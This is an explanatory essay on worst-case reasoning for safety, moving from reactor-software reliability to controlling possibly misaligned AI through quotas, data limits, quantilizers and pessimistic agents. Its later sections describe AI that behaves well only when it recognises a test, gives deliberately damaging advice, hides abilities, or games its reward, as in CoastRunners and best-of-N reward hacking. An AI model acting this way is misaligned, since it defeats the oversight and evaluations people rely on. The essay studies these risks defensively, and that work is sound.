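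In the last row the tests are worthless, as they were for the maximin follower with Savage's ladder. In the middle row they help a great deal at first, but the last 41,400 add almost nothing. The assessor never said that the software might be better than 1 in 10,000, so the worst prior assigns no probability to that.

Believing that the software may never fail therefore helps the assessor much more than believing that it is highly reliable, but it needs its own evidence, such as a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. If the assessor is only 50 per cent confident that the software never fails, the result after 4,600 tests is 1 in 16,500 instead of 1 in 117,000.

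The method also applies to pairs of programs. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013), the assessor gives a probability that two programs fail together no more often than independent ones would. Suppose that probability is 90 per cent and each program fails once in 1,000 demands. The worst possibility for the remaining 10 per cent is that both programs fail on exactly the same demands. The expected chance of a joint failure is then 0.9 × 10^−6 + 0.1 × 10^−3, or about 1 in 9,900, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

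In 2019 Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to road tests of autonomous vehicles. Few people would claim that a car driven by machine learning might be perfect, so the table's middle row usually applies. Once the test miles have confirmed the reliability the assessor was willing to defend at the start, further miles do little to support a stronger claim.

### A backup that may be perfect

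The Sizewell B backup is simple enough that an assessor might believe it has no design faults. Littlewood proposed using this possibility to avoid the problem of dependent failures in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, and he and Rushby developed the argument.

Let A be the complex system and B the simple one, and call B perfect if no demand will ever make it fail. If B is perfect, the two together can't fail, because B will trip the reactor. If B is imperfect, assume the worst and suppose that it fails whenever A does. The pair then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B has a fault is a fixed fact about its design, so for given values of the two probabilities it carries no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The probabilities therefore multiply:

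P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

No covariance appears, because B's perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next.

The assessor doesn't know the two probabilities, and whatever makes one higher than expected may also raise the other. Suppose the engineers were equally likely to have understood the reactor well or misunderstood it. If they understood it, A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect. If they misunderstood it, both figures are 19 times higher. The averages are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which multiply to 1 in 100,000, but the average of the product is almost twice that.

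Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C for faults common to both systems, such as a mistaken safety requirement or a shared sensor, and assuming that any such fault makes both fail. The bound becomes approximately

C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

With C at 1 in 100,000, A at 1 in 1,000 and B at 1 in 100, the result is 2 in 100,000. This is a general example, not an assessment of Sizewell B, but the result is 200 times the 1 in 10 million that Sizewell B needed. Half comes from C and half from the product of A and B, so closing the gap means lowering both. Littlewood and Rushby think 1 in 10 million is plausible for shared causes alone, but they use a higher figure because C must also cover any remaining connection between the assessor's doubts. If C is 1 in 10 million and B's chance of imperfection is 1 in 10,000, the lowest they call credible, the result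 falls to 2 in 10 million. Further testing of the software would then help little, because half of the remaining risk comes from faults the two systems share.

*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, takes another approach, which makes no assumption about how the doubts are related. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90 per cent confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, can be at least 85 per cent confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million. The calculation multiplies the two bounds and adds the 5 and 10 per cent doubts. But it sets no useful limit on the failure probability if the doubts prove justified. In the worst case, there is a 5 per cent chance that A always fails and B is also imperfect, so the expected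 chance that the pair fails is about 5 per cent.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. If the backup might still fail once in a billion demands, for example, the bound rises by at most one in a billion.

Adding a backup also makes needless shutdowns more likely, because either system can trigger one. Suppose the reactor needs to trip once a year, and the backup lowers the chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 100,000 but causes one needless shutdown every ten years. Ignoring the cost of building it, the backup is worthwhile if a failure to trip is more than about 100 times as bad as a needless shutdown, which is easily the case for a nuclear reactor.

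### What makes a loss limit credible

None of these figures puts an upper limit on the damage if both systems fail. The backup makes an accident less likely, but maximin doesn't take likelihood into account. Suppose the backup costs 1 and an accident costs 1,000. The worst payoff is −1,001 with the backup and −1,000 without it, so under maximin the operator leaves it out. Under minimax regret the operator installs it, because the largest regret from installing it is 1, while the largest regret from leaving it out is 999, when the computers fail and the backup would have worked.

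The inspectorate avoided maximin's answer by using probabilities to decide which states matter most. Under its principles of the 1990s, the designers had to provide protection against any initial fault expected more than once in 100,000 years. They also had to analyse rarer sequences of events, mainly to plan how to manage an accident. By this standard, a system can count as bounded-loss even though a catastrophe remains possible, if the evidence puts the catastrophe below an agreed frequency. This rule is sensible for pipe breaks and power cuts, which have records. But the evidence can't establish the frequency of a design fault in new software, so the argument for safety has to rest mostly on the simple backup.

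The evidence for a loss limit should therefore concern whatever stops the harm, and it should hold however badly the opaque system behaves. A backup doesn't qualify if the opaque system can override it. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby describe how faulty computers had failed to move the fuel between tanks. An independent device monitored the fuel level, but its alarm depended on the aircraft's warning computer, which ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed and did not detect that they had.

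Being able to inspect a system isn't enough either. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because software reused from Ariane 4 met launch conditions it wasn't designed for. Engineers could read every line of that code, but their list of possible states left out those conditions.

The opposite case is an opaque system whose outputs someone can check. In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because nobody could readily validate the networks' recommendations. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that people can use a model safely without understanding its internal workings if they can check its outputs independently, and that such understanding is not enough to make its use safe. They cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect a hazard in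 a model's internal activity and how well the model's answers reflected it.

How much a check limits harm depends on the kind of check. A proof checker can reject every invalid proof, whatever program wrote it, but it can't establish whether the theorem is the one people needed. A test suite only samples the possible outputs, so the arithmetic of failure-free testing applies again. It may apply less well than at Sizewell B, because a reactor's software usually can't distinguish a test from an emergency, while a language model may be able to. Konrad and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, could often distinguish evaluations from real use, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even 46,000 tests without a failure may be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

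They propose authorising each use of a model separately, and only if it meets all six requirements, which include independent checks, monitoring and a way to withdraw permission. Strong results on some requirements can't make up for failing another. They compare this with surgery, where hospitals rely on exams, supervision and the power to stop someone practising, without needing a theory of how the surgeon's brain works. The comparison is persuasive for a model that reads X-rays under a doctor's supervision, because early mistakes affect few patients and the hospital can learn from them. It is much weaker for a reactor, where withdrawing permission after the first serious failure would do nothing to limit the damage.

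## Delegating decisions to an AI whose aims are unknown

A hospital can learn from an AI's early mistakes only if someone notices them, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well until its decisions have real consequences. Economists have begun to study what an operator should do when nobody can check the AI's individual decisions or its aims. In their models, the AI knows more than the operator and either shares the operator's aims or works against them, but it has no hidden fault.

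In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) describe a designer who must decide which patients receive a risky treatment. The designer's payoff is 1 for treating a patient who benefits, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. The designer knows how often the treatment helps in each group of patients, such as an age band, but not which individuals it will help. An AI with richer data, such as scans or clinical notes, can better predict who will benefit. An aligned AI uses the data to maximize the designer's payoff, and a misaligned AI uses the data to minimize it.

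The designer has two safeguards, a quota and a limit on how informative the AI's data are. The quota fixes the share of each group that receives treatment and leaves the AI to pick the patients. It is easy to enforce because a hospital can count the patients it treated without understanding why the AI chose them.

### A group in which treatment helps 60 per cent

In a group of 100 patients, treatment would benefit 60 and harm 40. Without the AI, the designer does best to treat everyone, which gains 60 and loses 40, an average payoff of 0.2 per patient. If an AI with unrestricted data must choose 60 patients to treat, an aligned AI picks the 60 who would benefit, for an average payoff of 0.6. A misaligned AI picks all 40 who would be harmed and 20 who would benefit, for an average payoff of −0.2.

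The possible gain and the possible loss are both 0.4. Compared with treating everyone, the AI's only power is to leave 40 patients out. Each omission saves 1 if the patient wouldn't have benefited and costs 1 if the patient would have. A different quota changes the number of omissions but not what is at stake in each:

| Share treated | Best payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
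| 80% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Treating fewer than 60 per cent is never worthwhile, because treating some larger share always improves both the best and the worst payoff. If treatment helps fewer than half of a group, the designer starts from treating nobody, and the AI can add patients, each of whom gains or loses 1. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with unrestricted data the best quotas always trade gains for losses one for one. A designer who cares more about the worst case than the best case therefore does not use the AI.

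The quota is still needed, because without it a misaligned AI could treat only the 40 patients who don't benefit, for a payoff of −0.4. *Friend or Foe* (2025), an earlier version of the model, shows how hard this can be to detect. In its example, the designer knows that 40 per cent of a population need treatment. The AI reports that two thirds of one subgroup need it, that this subgroup makes up 60 per cent of the population, and that nobody else needs it. The report fits the overall figure, so the designer treats the whole subgroup, but everyone who needs treatment is in the other one. With the payoffs above, the loss is 0.6 per person, and a quota of 40 per cent would have limited it to 0.4.

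### Limiting the data in one direction

Limits on what the data can reveal can increase the possible gain relative to the possible loss. In the group of 100, suppose the data might single out patients who won't benefit, but can't identify any set of patients whose chance of benefiting is above 75 per cent. The designer sets the number treated at 80. At best, the AI leaves out 20 patients who wouldn't have benefited, and the payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.4. At worst, it leaves out the 20 with the highest chance of benefiting, but only 15 of them would have benefited. The 5 correct omissions offset part of the harm, so the payoff falls only to 0.1, and the possible gain is now twice the possible loss.

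The limit has to apply to the right kind of information. When the designer would otherwise treat everyone, an aligned AI needs to know who won't benefit, while a misaligned AI needs to know who will. Making all the data vaguer backfires. Suppose the hospital replaces each record, with probability 62.5 per cent, by that of a random patient from the same group. No set of patients then appears to have more than a 75 per cent chance of benefiting, but none appears to have less than a 37.5 per cent chance either:

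| Data the AI receives, with 80% treated | Best payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.40 | 0 |
| No chance of benefit above 75% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Random replacement of records | 0.25 | 0.10 |

With random replacement the AI can gain 0.05 or lose 0.10, a worse ratio than with no limit at all.

How tight the limit should be depends on the designer's caution. Fudenberg and Liang use Hurwicz weighting, with a weight η on the worst payoff and 1 − η on the best. (In the earlier notation, η is 1 − a.) Let p be the share who benefit, here 0.6, and t the highest chance of benefit that the data can reveal. The designer treats a share p/t, so the AI leaves out 1 − p/t. Each omission gains 1 at best and loses 2t − 1 at worst. The weighted gain over treating everyone is therefore

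(1 − p/t) · (1 − 2ηt).

Lowering t reduces the number of patients the AI can leave out but makes each omission safer. The best compromise is t = √(p/2η), as long as this lies between p and 1. For the 60 per cent group it gives:

| Weight on the worst case (η) | Highest chance of benefit the data may reveal | Share treated | Best payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | 100% | 60% | 0.60 | −0.20 |
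| 0.5 | 77% | 77% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 65% | 92% | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 5/6 or more | 60% (no information) | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In groups where treatment helps fewer than half of patients, the limit is reversed, so the AI is allowed to learn who will certainly benefit but not who will certainly be harmed. Fudenberg and Liang give the example of a group in which treatment helps four patients in nine and η, the weight on the worst payoff, is 5/8. With unrestricted data and a quota of four ninths, the weighted payoff is −1/9, which is worse than treating nobody. If the data can't identify anyone with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting, and the quota is one sixth, the best payoff is 1/6, the worst is −1/18 and the weighted payoff is 1/36.

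### Which groups to hand over

Fudenberg and Liang show that a designer should rely on the AI first in the groups where the baseline evidence is least decisive, meaning those with success rates closest to one half. In their example, a more cautious designer withdraws the AI from one age group after another:

| Age group | Share who benefit | The designer stops relying on the AI when η reaches |
|---|---|---|
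| 18–39 | 44% | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0.56 |

The reason is that a limit on the data can't be tighter than the group's average. Among the over-75s, the highest chance of benefit the designer can guarantee for the patients the AI picks is 10 per cent. A misaligned AI can then lose up to 0.8 on each patient it adds, while an aligned one can gain 1. Among the youngest patients, the limit can be as high as 44 per cent, which reduces the worst-case loss to 0.11 per patient for the same possible gain.

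Fudenberg and Liang's risk-reward frontier plots the best payoff against the worst for every plan that no other plan beats on both. If the data limits stay fixed and only the quotas vary, the frontier is a chain of straight segments, one for each group the AI can usefully handle. A designer moving towards more risk first hands the AI the group with the most gain per unit of possible loss, then the group with the next most. Adjusting the data limits as well pushes the frontier outwards, so the designer gives up less in the worst case for the same best case.

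The pure maximin designer (η = 1), at one end of the frontier, does not rely on the AI in any group. Ignoring the AI guarantees the baseline payoff, and giving it discretion cannot raise the worst payoff above that, however skilled the AI is or however many lives it might save. For all other designers, the answer depends on η, which the medical records do not determine.

Minimax regret, which Fudenberg and Liang don't use, does recommend some reliance on the AI. If the best and worst cases are the only two states, the designer in the 60 per cent group should let the data reveal chances of benefit up to 80 per cent and treat 75 per cent of patients. The payoff is then 0.45 in the best case, 0.15 less than with perfect targeting, and 0.05 in the worst case, 0.15 less than if the designer ignored the AI. A Hurwicz designer with η at about 0.47 would make the same choice. As with the mixtures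 of two systems, this weight comes from the payoffs and isn't evidence about the AI.

### Advice that is honest with a known probability

One way to give the weight a meaning is to read it as a probability. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study a decision maker who receives advice from an AI and keeps the final say. With probability α the AI reports honestly what it believes. Otherwise it may report anything, and the decision maker prepares for the most damaging reports. The decision maker therefore maximises

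α · (expected payoff from honest reports) + (1 − α) · (expected payoff from the worst reports).

This is close to Hurwicz weighting, with α as the weight on the good case, but α now reflects a judgment about the AI rather than the chooser's temperament.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best policy is to trust moderate reports and tone down extreme ones. They illustrate it with a doctor who must decide whether a patient needs more tests. The AI reports the probability that the patient is ill, and the doctor combines the report with an independent judgement. When a missed illness and a needless test are equally bad, and every probability of illness is equally common in the AI's honest reports and in the doctor's own judgements, the range of reports to take at face value is:

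| Chance that the AI is honest (α) | Reports to take at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose α is 90 per cent, the AI reports a 99 per cent chance of illness, and the doctor would otherwise have said 20 per cent. Taken at face value, the report would raise the doctor's estimate to 96 per cent. Under the policy, the doctor treats the report as 76 per cent, which gives a combined estimate of 44 per cent, so the doctor orders no further tests. Some reports above 76 per cent are honest, and others come from a dishonest AI that believes the patient is healthy. The policy uses 76 per cent because that is the share of patients who are ill across all these reports. If missing an illness is worse than a needless test, the range shifts upwards, and the doctor becomes more sceptical of reassuring reports.

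When there are only two possible states, such as ill and healthy, the advice is worthless unless α, the probability that the AI is honest, exceeds one half, because a dishonest AI can reverse its reports and cancel out the honest ones. With more states, cancelling them out is harder. Suppose a patient has one of ten equally likely diseases and the AI knows which. A dishonest AI has to spread its lies over nine wrong answers, so even when α is only 20 per cent, the AI's report doubles the probability of the disease it names, from 10 to 20 per cent. Dworczak and Smolin show that the threshold for α can be as low as one divided by the number of states.

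If the decision maker has only two actions and no information of their own, the best policy is usually to trust every report or none, so the two models can be compared. In the 60 per cent group, a doctor who follows the AI's recommendation for every patient gets 0.6 per patient if the AI is honest and −0.4 if it recommends exactly the wrong patients. Following it beats treating everyone only when α is above 60 per cent. A quota of 60 patients raises the worst payoff to −0.2 and lowers the required α to 50 per cent. Adding the best limits on the data lowers it to 17 per cent, but the benefit near that point is tiny, and even when α is 30 per cent the AI adds only 0.007 per patient.

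These thresholds are useful because people can use evidence to debate a probability of honesty. But Dworczak and Smolin treat α as known, and for a new AI system there may be no agreement on its value. A hospital that knew only that α lies between 40 and 95 per cent would use 40 per cent under multiple-prior maximin and, according to the table, ignore the AI.

### Splitting traffic between models

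Operators can also hedge by running two models. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, give the example of a company that sends 90 per cent of its traffic to a powerful but risky model and 10 per cent to a very robust fallback. Each party with a veto, such as a safety team or a compliance office, scores every option from 0 to 1 and accepts a mixture if its average score reaches that party's minimum. A mixture can pass when no single model does:

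| Party | Score for model A | Score for model B | Score for model C | Minimum | Score for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Here 25 per cent of the traffic goes to model A, 60 per cent to B and 15 per cent to C. The parties never have to reveal their scores. An algorithm proposes mixtures, which each party accepts or rejects, and works out the requirements of those who object. It either finds a mixture that everyone accepts or proves that none exists. For example, if one party requires at least 60 per cent of the traffic on one model and another requires at least 60 per cent on a different one, no mixture satisfies both, and the company needs a better set of models to choose from.

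The method treats a risk as tolerable when the average score is high enough, which suits frequent, small failures but is poorly suited to rare, severe ones. Suppose the risky model causes a disaster once in a million requests, independently each time, and the company handles a million requests. The chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent if the risky model handles every request, 59 per cent if it handles nine tenths of them, and still 10 per cent if it handles only a tenth. Scoring outcomes from 0 to 1 also limits how much a disaster can lower the average. A party that scores a disaster 0 and normal service 1, and sets its minimum average at 0.6, would accept a 40 per cent chance of disaster, so anyone who fears a catastrophe has to set a minimum very close to 1.

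*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a worst-case rule to choose a lottery over models, looking for the one that does best against the least favourable mix of users. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how far that mix may depart from the one in the data, and the method can also respect a budget. On held-out votes, these lotteries improved the guaranteed win rates across groups of users. The method protects a minority whom the most popular model serves badly, but it doesn't address a failure that harms everyone.

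In medicine, *Safe to Stop?* (2026) applies randomisation to AI agents that decide when they have enough information for a diagnosis. At the start of each case, the system randomly picks one of several fixed policies, regardless of the patient's characteristics, and uses it throughout. The researchers choose the cheapest mixture of policies that meets targets for the error rate and for the share of cases in which the agent gives a diagnosis, then test it on new cases.

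Drawing at random ignores what the operator knows about individual cases. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) describes a system that uses a small, fast language model and switches to a larger one that reasons at length on the requests where this helps most. At the same measured risk, it needed 12 to 19 per cent less computation than random switching. But the operator has to measure the risk on past requests, and a misaligned model could behave well on all of them.

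### Testing the assumptions

Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer knows how often treatment helps in each group. A small error may do little harm. Suppose the designer believes the rate is 60 per cent, treats 80 patients in 100 and limits the data to chances of 75 per cent. If the true rate is 50 per cent, every payoff falls by 0.2, but the AI still adds 0.2 at best and subtracts 0.1 at worst, compared with treating everyone. If the true rate is 40 per cent, the plan's payoff is 0 at best and −0.3 at worst, and the designer should have treated nobody. Errors matter most when the believed and true rates are on opposite sides of 50 per cent, and the designer hands the groups closest to 50 per cent to the AI first. Manski's work on missing outcomes shows that even complete records of past patients may leave such a rate uncertain by tens of percentage points.

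Setting the limits on the data takes even more knowledge. The designer must be sure that nothing in a scan or a page of notes could identify patients with more than a 75 per cent chance of benefiting, while not knowing how the data relate to the outcome. Someone who understood the data that well might be able to use them without the AI. Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that their limits are abstract and suggest deriving them from the statistical properties of the data. Testing the AI won't establish the limits. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models an AI whose aims and abilities are both unknown, and which can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. A test can therefore show that an AI is able to pick out certain patients, but not that it is unable to.

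Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that the central worry is an AI that causes harm as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, which should be less bad than deliberate malice by an equally capable AI. In the 60 per cent group, an AI indifferent to patients' health might fill a quota of 60 more or less at random, for a payoff of 0.12, compared with −0.2 from a hostile AI and 0.2 from treating everyone. But an indifferent AI might not choose at random. If it tried to save money, it might leave out the patients who were most expensive to treat, who might also be the ones who needed treatment most. Dworczak and Smolin defend planning for the worst case because the decision maker can't rule out any output, whether or not the AI is hostile.

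These models also limit the harm each decision can do. Fudenberg and Liang's main results still hold when harm and benefit are unequal, but the case for using the AI weakens quickly as the harm grows relative to the benefit. Take a group in which treatment helps 40 per cent, and suppose that wrongly treating someone does c times as much harm as a successful treatment does good. The designer stops relying on the AI when η reaches 1/(0.6 · (1 + c)), which is 0.83 if c is 1, about 0.17 if c is 9 and less than 0.002 if c is 999. If no limit on c is credible, any positive weight on the worst case rules the AI out, and Hurwicz weighting gives the same answer as maximin. As at Sizewell B, the operator needs evidence that the loss is limited even if the AI behaves badly.

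Finally, the AI in these models can only pick patients or give advice. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats an AI's reach, meaning what it is able to do, as a separate factor alongside its values and its accuracy. An AI may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated ways of manipulating others, and it may create situations that people would never have faced. Herrmann and colleagues compare expected values and find that delegating every kind of decision requires almost perfectly aligned values, while delegating one kind can be worthwhile despite considerable misalignment. Their comparison requires probabilities for the problems the AI would meet or create, which are hard to supply for situations nobody has yet seen.

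The harm an AI could do outside its assigned task can outweigh everything the safeguards achieve. With 80 of 100 patients treated and the 75 per cent limit on the data, using the AI gains 20 units at best and loses 10 at worst. If η is 0.5, the designer should use it only if a misaligned AI could do less than 10 units of harm elsewhere, the equivalent of wrongly treating ten patients. An AI that could alter prescriptions or shut down the hospital's computers might do far more harm, and neither the quota nor the limit on the data would stop it.

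## AI agents built or trained to limit the worst case

A hospital's quota limits an AI from outside. Some researchers have instead tried to change how an AI agent, a program that acts to achieve a goal, chooses its actions.

Designers usually have an agent maximise a measurable goal, and that goal often leaves out something they care about. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of a program trained to score highly in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled repeatedly to hit the same boost and never finished the race. An agent told to make money on the stock market might similarly cause a crash, because nothing in its goal counts against one. Designers can add a penalty for crashes, but they can only penalise the kinds of failure they have thought of.

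### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designers start with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a human trader would take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they score on the measured goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its trusted probability. If q is 1, it imitates the trader. As q shrinks, it acts more like a maximiser that considers only actions the trader might take.

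Suppose a trader is equally likely to propose any of 10,000 plans, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans. If the most profitable plan works by crashing the market, a maximiser always chooses it, while the quantilizer chooses it one time in 100.

The general guarantee has a short proof. Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, and h(a) its hidden cost, meaning any harm that the measured goal leaves out. The quantilizer concentrates all its choices on a fraction q of the trusted distribution, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

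Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If hidden costs are never negative, multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · h(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, or 100 times when q is 0.01. In the trading example, suppose the crash costs 1 million and no other plan has a hidden cost. The expected hidden cost is then 100 for the trader, 10,000 for the quantilizer and 1 million for the maximiser.

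The guarantee holds for the worst way of distributing the hidden costs across actions, given their average under the trusted distribution, so nobody has to know which actions carry them. This makes the rule a form of maximin. Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does, all the hidden cost might fall on that action. Among the strategies that never do this, the quantilizer has the highest measured score. Carey points out that this counts against a common compromise, in which the agent maximises a weighted sum of its score and its similarity to human behaviour. Such an agent can settle on a single action. If the trusted distribution contains 10,000 equally likely plans, the chosen plan becomes 10,000 times as likely as it was under that distribution.

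The choice of q depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. Suppose its measured scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and its average hidden cost is k. The top fraction q has an average score of 100 − 50q, so the result after hidden costs is at least 100 − 50q − k/q on average:

| q | Average measured score | Guaranteed result if k = 0.005 | If k = 0.5 | If k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 50 | 49.5 | 0 |
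| 0.1 | 95 | 95 | 90 | −405 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 99 | 49.5 | −4,900 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 95 | −400 | −49,900 |

The best q is the square root of k/50. It is 0.01 in the third column, 0.1 in the fourth and 1 in the last, where the designers should just imitate the baseline. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 50 million is enough to produce an average hidden loss of 50, so the baseline doesn't have to be reckless.

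### When the baseline has a tail risk of its own

Suppose human traders cause a disaster once in a million actions. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer might cause one as often as once in 10,000 actions. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 per cent for the humans and up to 63 per cent for the quantilizer. If 1 in 100 trusted actions is disastrous and the disastrous ones score highest, the quantilizer picks a disastrous action every time.

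To keep the quantilizer's risk at one in a million, the designers would need a baseline with a risk of one in 100 million. Showing this with 99 per cent confidence would take about 460 million human actions without a disaster, by the arithmetic of failure-free testing used at Sizewell B. If the possible loss has no ceiling, the baseline's expected hidden loss may have none either, and multiplying it by 100 then gives no guarantee. The quantilizer is useful when people's ordinary behaviour is very safe and the danger comes from strange actions they would hardly ever take. MIRI acknowledges that much depends on how the designers specify the distribution, and that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

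The proof also assumed that hidden costs are never negative, so actions have no hidden benefits. Suppose half the trusted actions have a hidden cost of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 1,000. The baseline's average hidden cost is zero, but if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 has an expected hidden cost of 1,000. Carey shows that a weaker guarantee still holds if hidden benefits have a limit. If neither benefits nor harms have a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If harms have a limit but benefits don't, either imitating or maximising has a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between.

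Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed measure of success: distance to the right for a car that had to reach a finish line, forward lean for a hopping robot, and the game score in a pinball game where players can score indefinitely by trapping the ball. In all three, the program that maximised the flawed measure scored well on it and badly on the real goal, and the quantilizers did better on the real goal. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q at 0.01 did much better in the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. Only the pinball game met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee, which limits the damage relative to the baseline but doesn't ensure an improvement on it.

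Users of language models often do something similar to quantilization, called best-of-N sampling. A model writes N responses, and a second model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, picks the one it rates highest. A response can be picked only if it is among the N, so it is at most N times as likely to be the output as it would be if the first model wrote just one response. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on hidden harm as a quantilizer with q at 0.01. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, best-of-100 averages 99.0 and the quantilizer averages 99.5.

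Increasing N can make the results worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as true quality falling past a threshold while the predicted rating keeps rising. In the table, the guaranteed result for k = 0.5 follows the same pattern, rising until q reaches 0.1 and then collapsing. Huang and Block's *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large, and proposes a more pessimistic selection method whose performance doesn't degrade as N grows. Sriraman and Block's *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) judges methods by how often the chosen response wins a pairwise comparison, and gives a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates reward hacking by that measure. But a method that wins nearly every comparison can still produce a disastrous response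 once in a million.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A quantilizer can only change how often its baseline's disasters happen. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent meant to avoid disasters that have never happened, including ones nobody has thought to list.

The agent has a collection of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after any action. The agent gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities as it learns. It then adds models to a set, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds a number β, and looks for the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set. This is multiple-prior maximin, with β determining which distributions are in the set. Ignoring the least probable models matters, because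 an agent that prepares for every conceivable outcome may do nothing useful. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, who found such extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful.

The agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a human, who then chooses the action. Suppose the agent has one new action and one familiar one, and four world-models:

| World-model | Probability | Value of new action | Value of familiar action |
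|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 8% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.5% | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model at random according to these probabilities, and one guess about how the mentor behaves. It calculates what following the mentor would be worth in that world. If this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, it defers. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero. If the agent is sure that the mentor would take the new action, and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the results are:

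| β | Models considered | Worst value of new action | Worst value of familiar action | Agent's own choice | Chance of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A | 0.9 | 0.5 | New | 0% |
| 0.95 | A, B | 0.6 | 0.5 | New | 13.5% |
| 0.99 | A, B, C | 0 | 0.5 | Familiar | 18.4% |
| 0.999 | A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | None | 100% |

Raising β adds models to the set, so the minimum value across them stays the same or falls. The mentor's value comes from a random draw that doesn't depend on β, so with the same beliefs, a more pessimistic agent is at least as likely to defer. In the last row, maximin alone wouldn't select an action, but the agent can still ask the mentor.

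### What the pessimistic agent avoids

The main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened. Imagine a doom model, in which the world works exactly as it really does until E happens and every reward afterwards is zero. If the agent initially gives this model a probability of w, then

chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − β)/w.

Until E happens, the doom model makes the same predictions as the true one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. The true model can lose some probability through bad luck, but the chance that its probability ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If β is close enough to 1, the doom model will therefore probably remain among those the agent considers. While it does, any action that brings about E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either finds another action with a positive worst-case value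 or, if every action has a value of zero, asks the mentor.

The designers never have to describe E, and the result covers harms that nobody recognises when they occur. But the result requires that the true world is among the agent's models, that a program within the models' limits on time and memory can detect E, and that real rewards always stay above some fixed positive level. The theorem also allows the mentor to cause E, so the designers have to trust the mentor not to. The agent is a mathematical ideal, because the calculations are intractable unless the collection of models is very simple.

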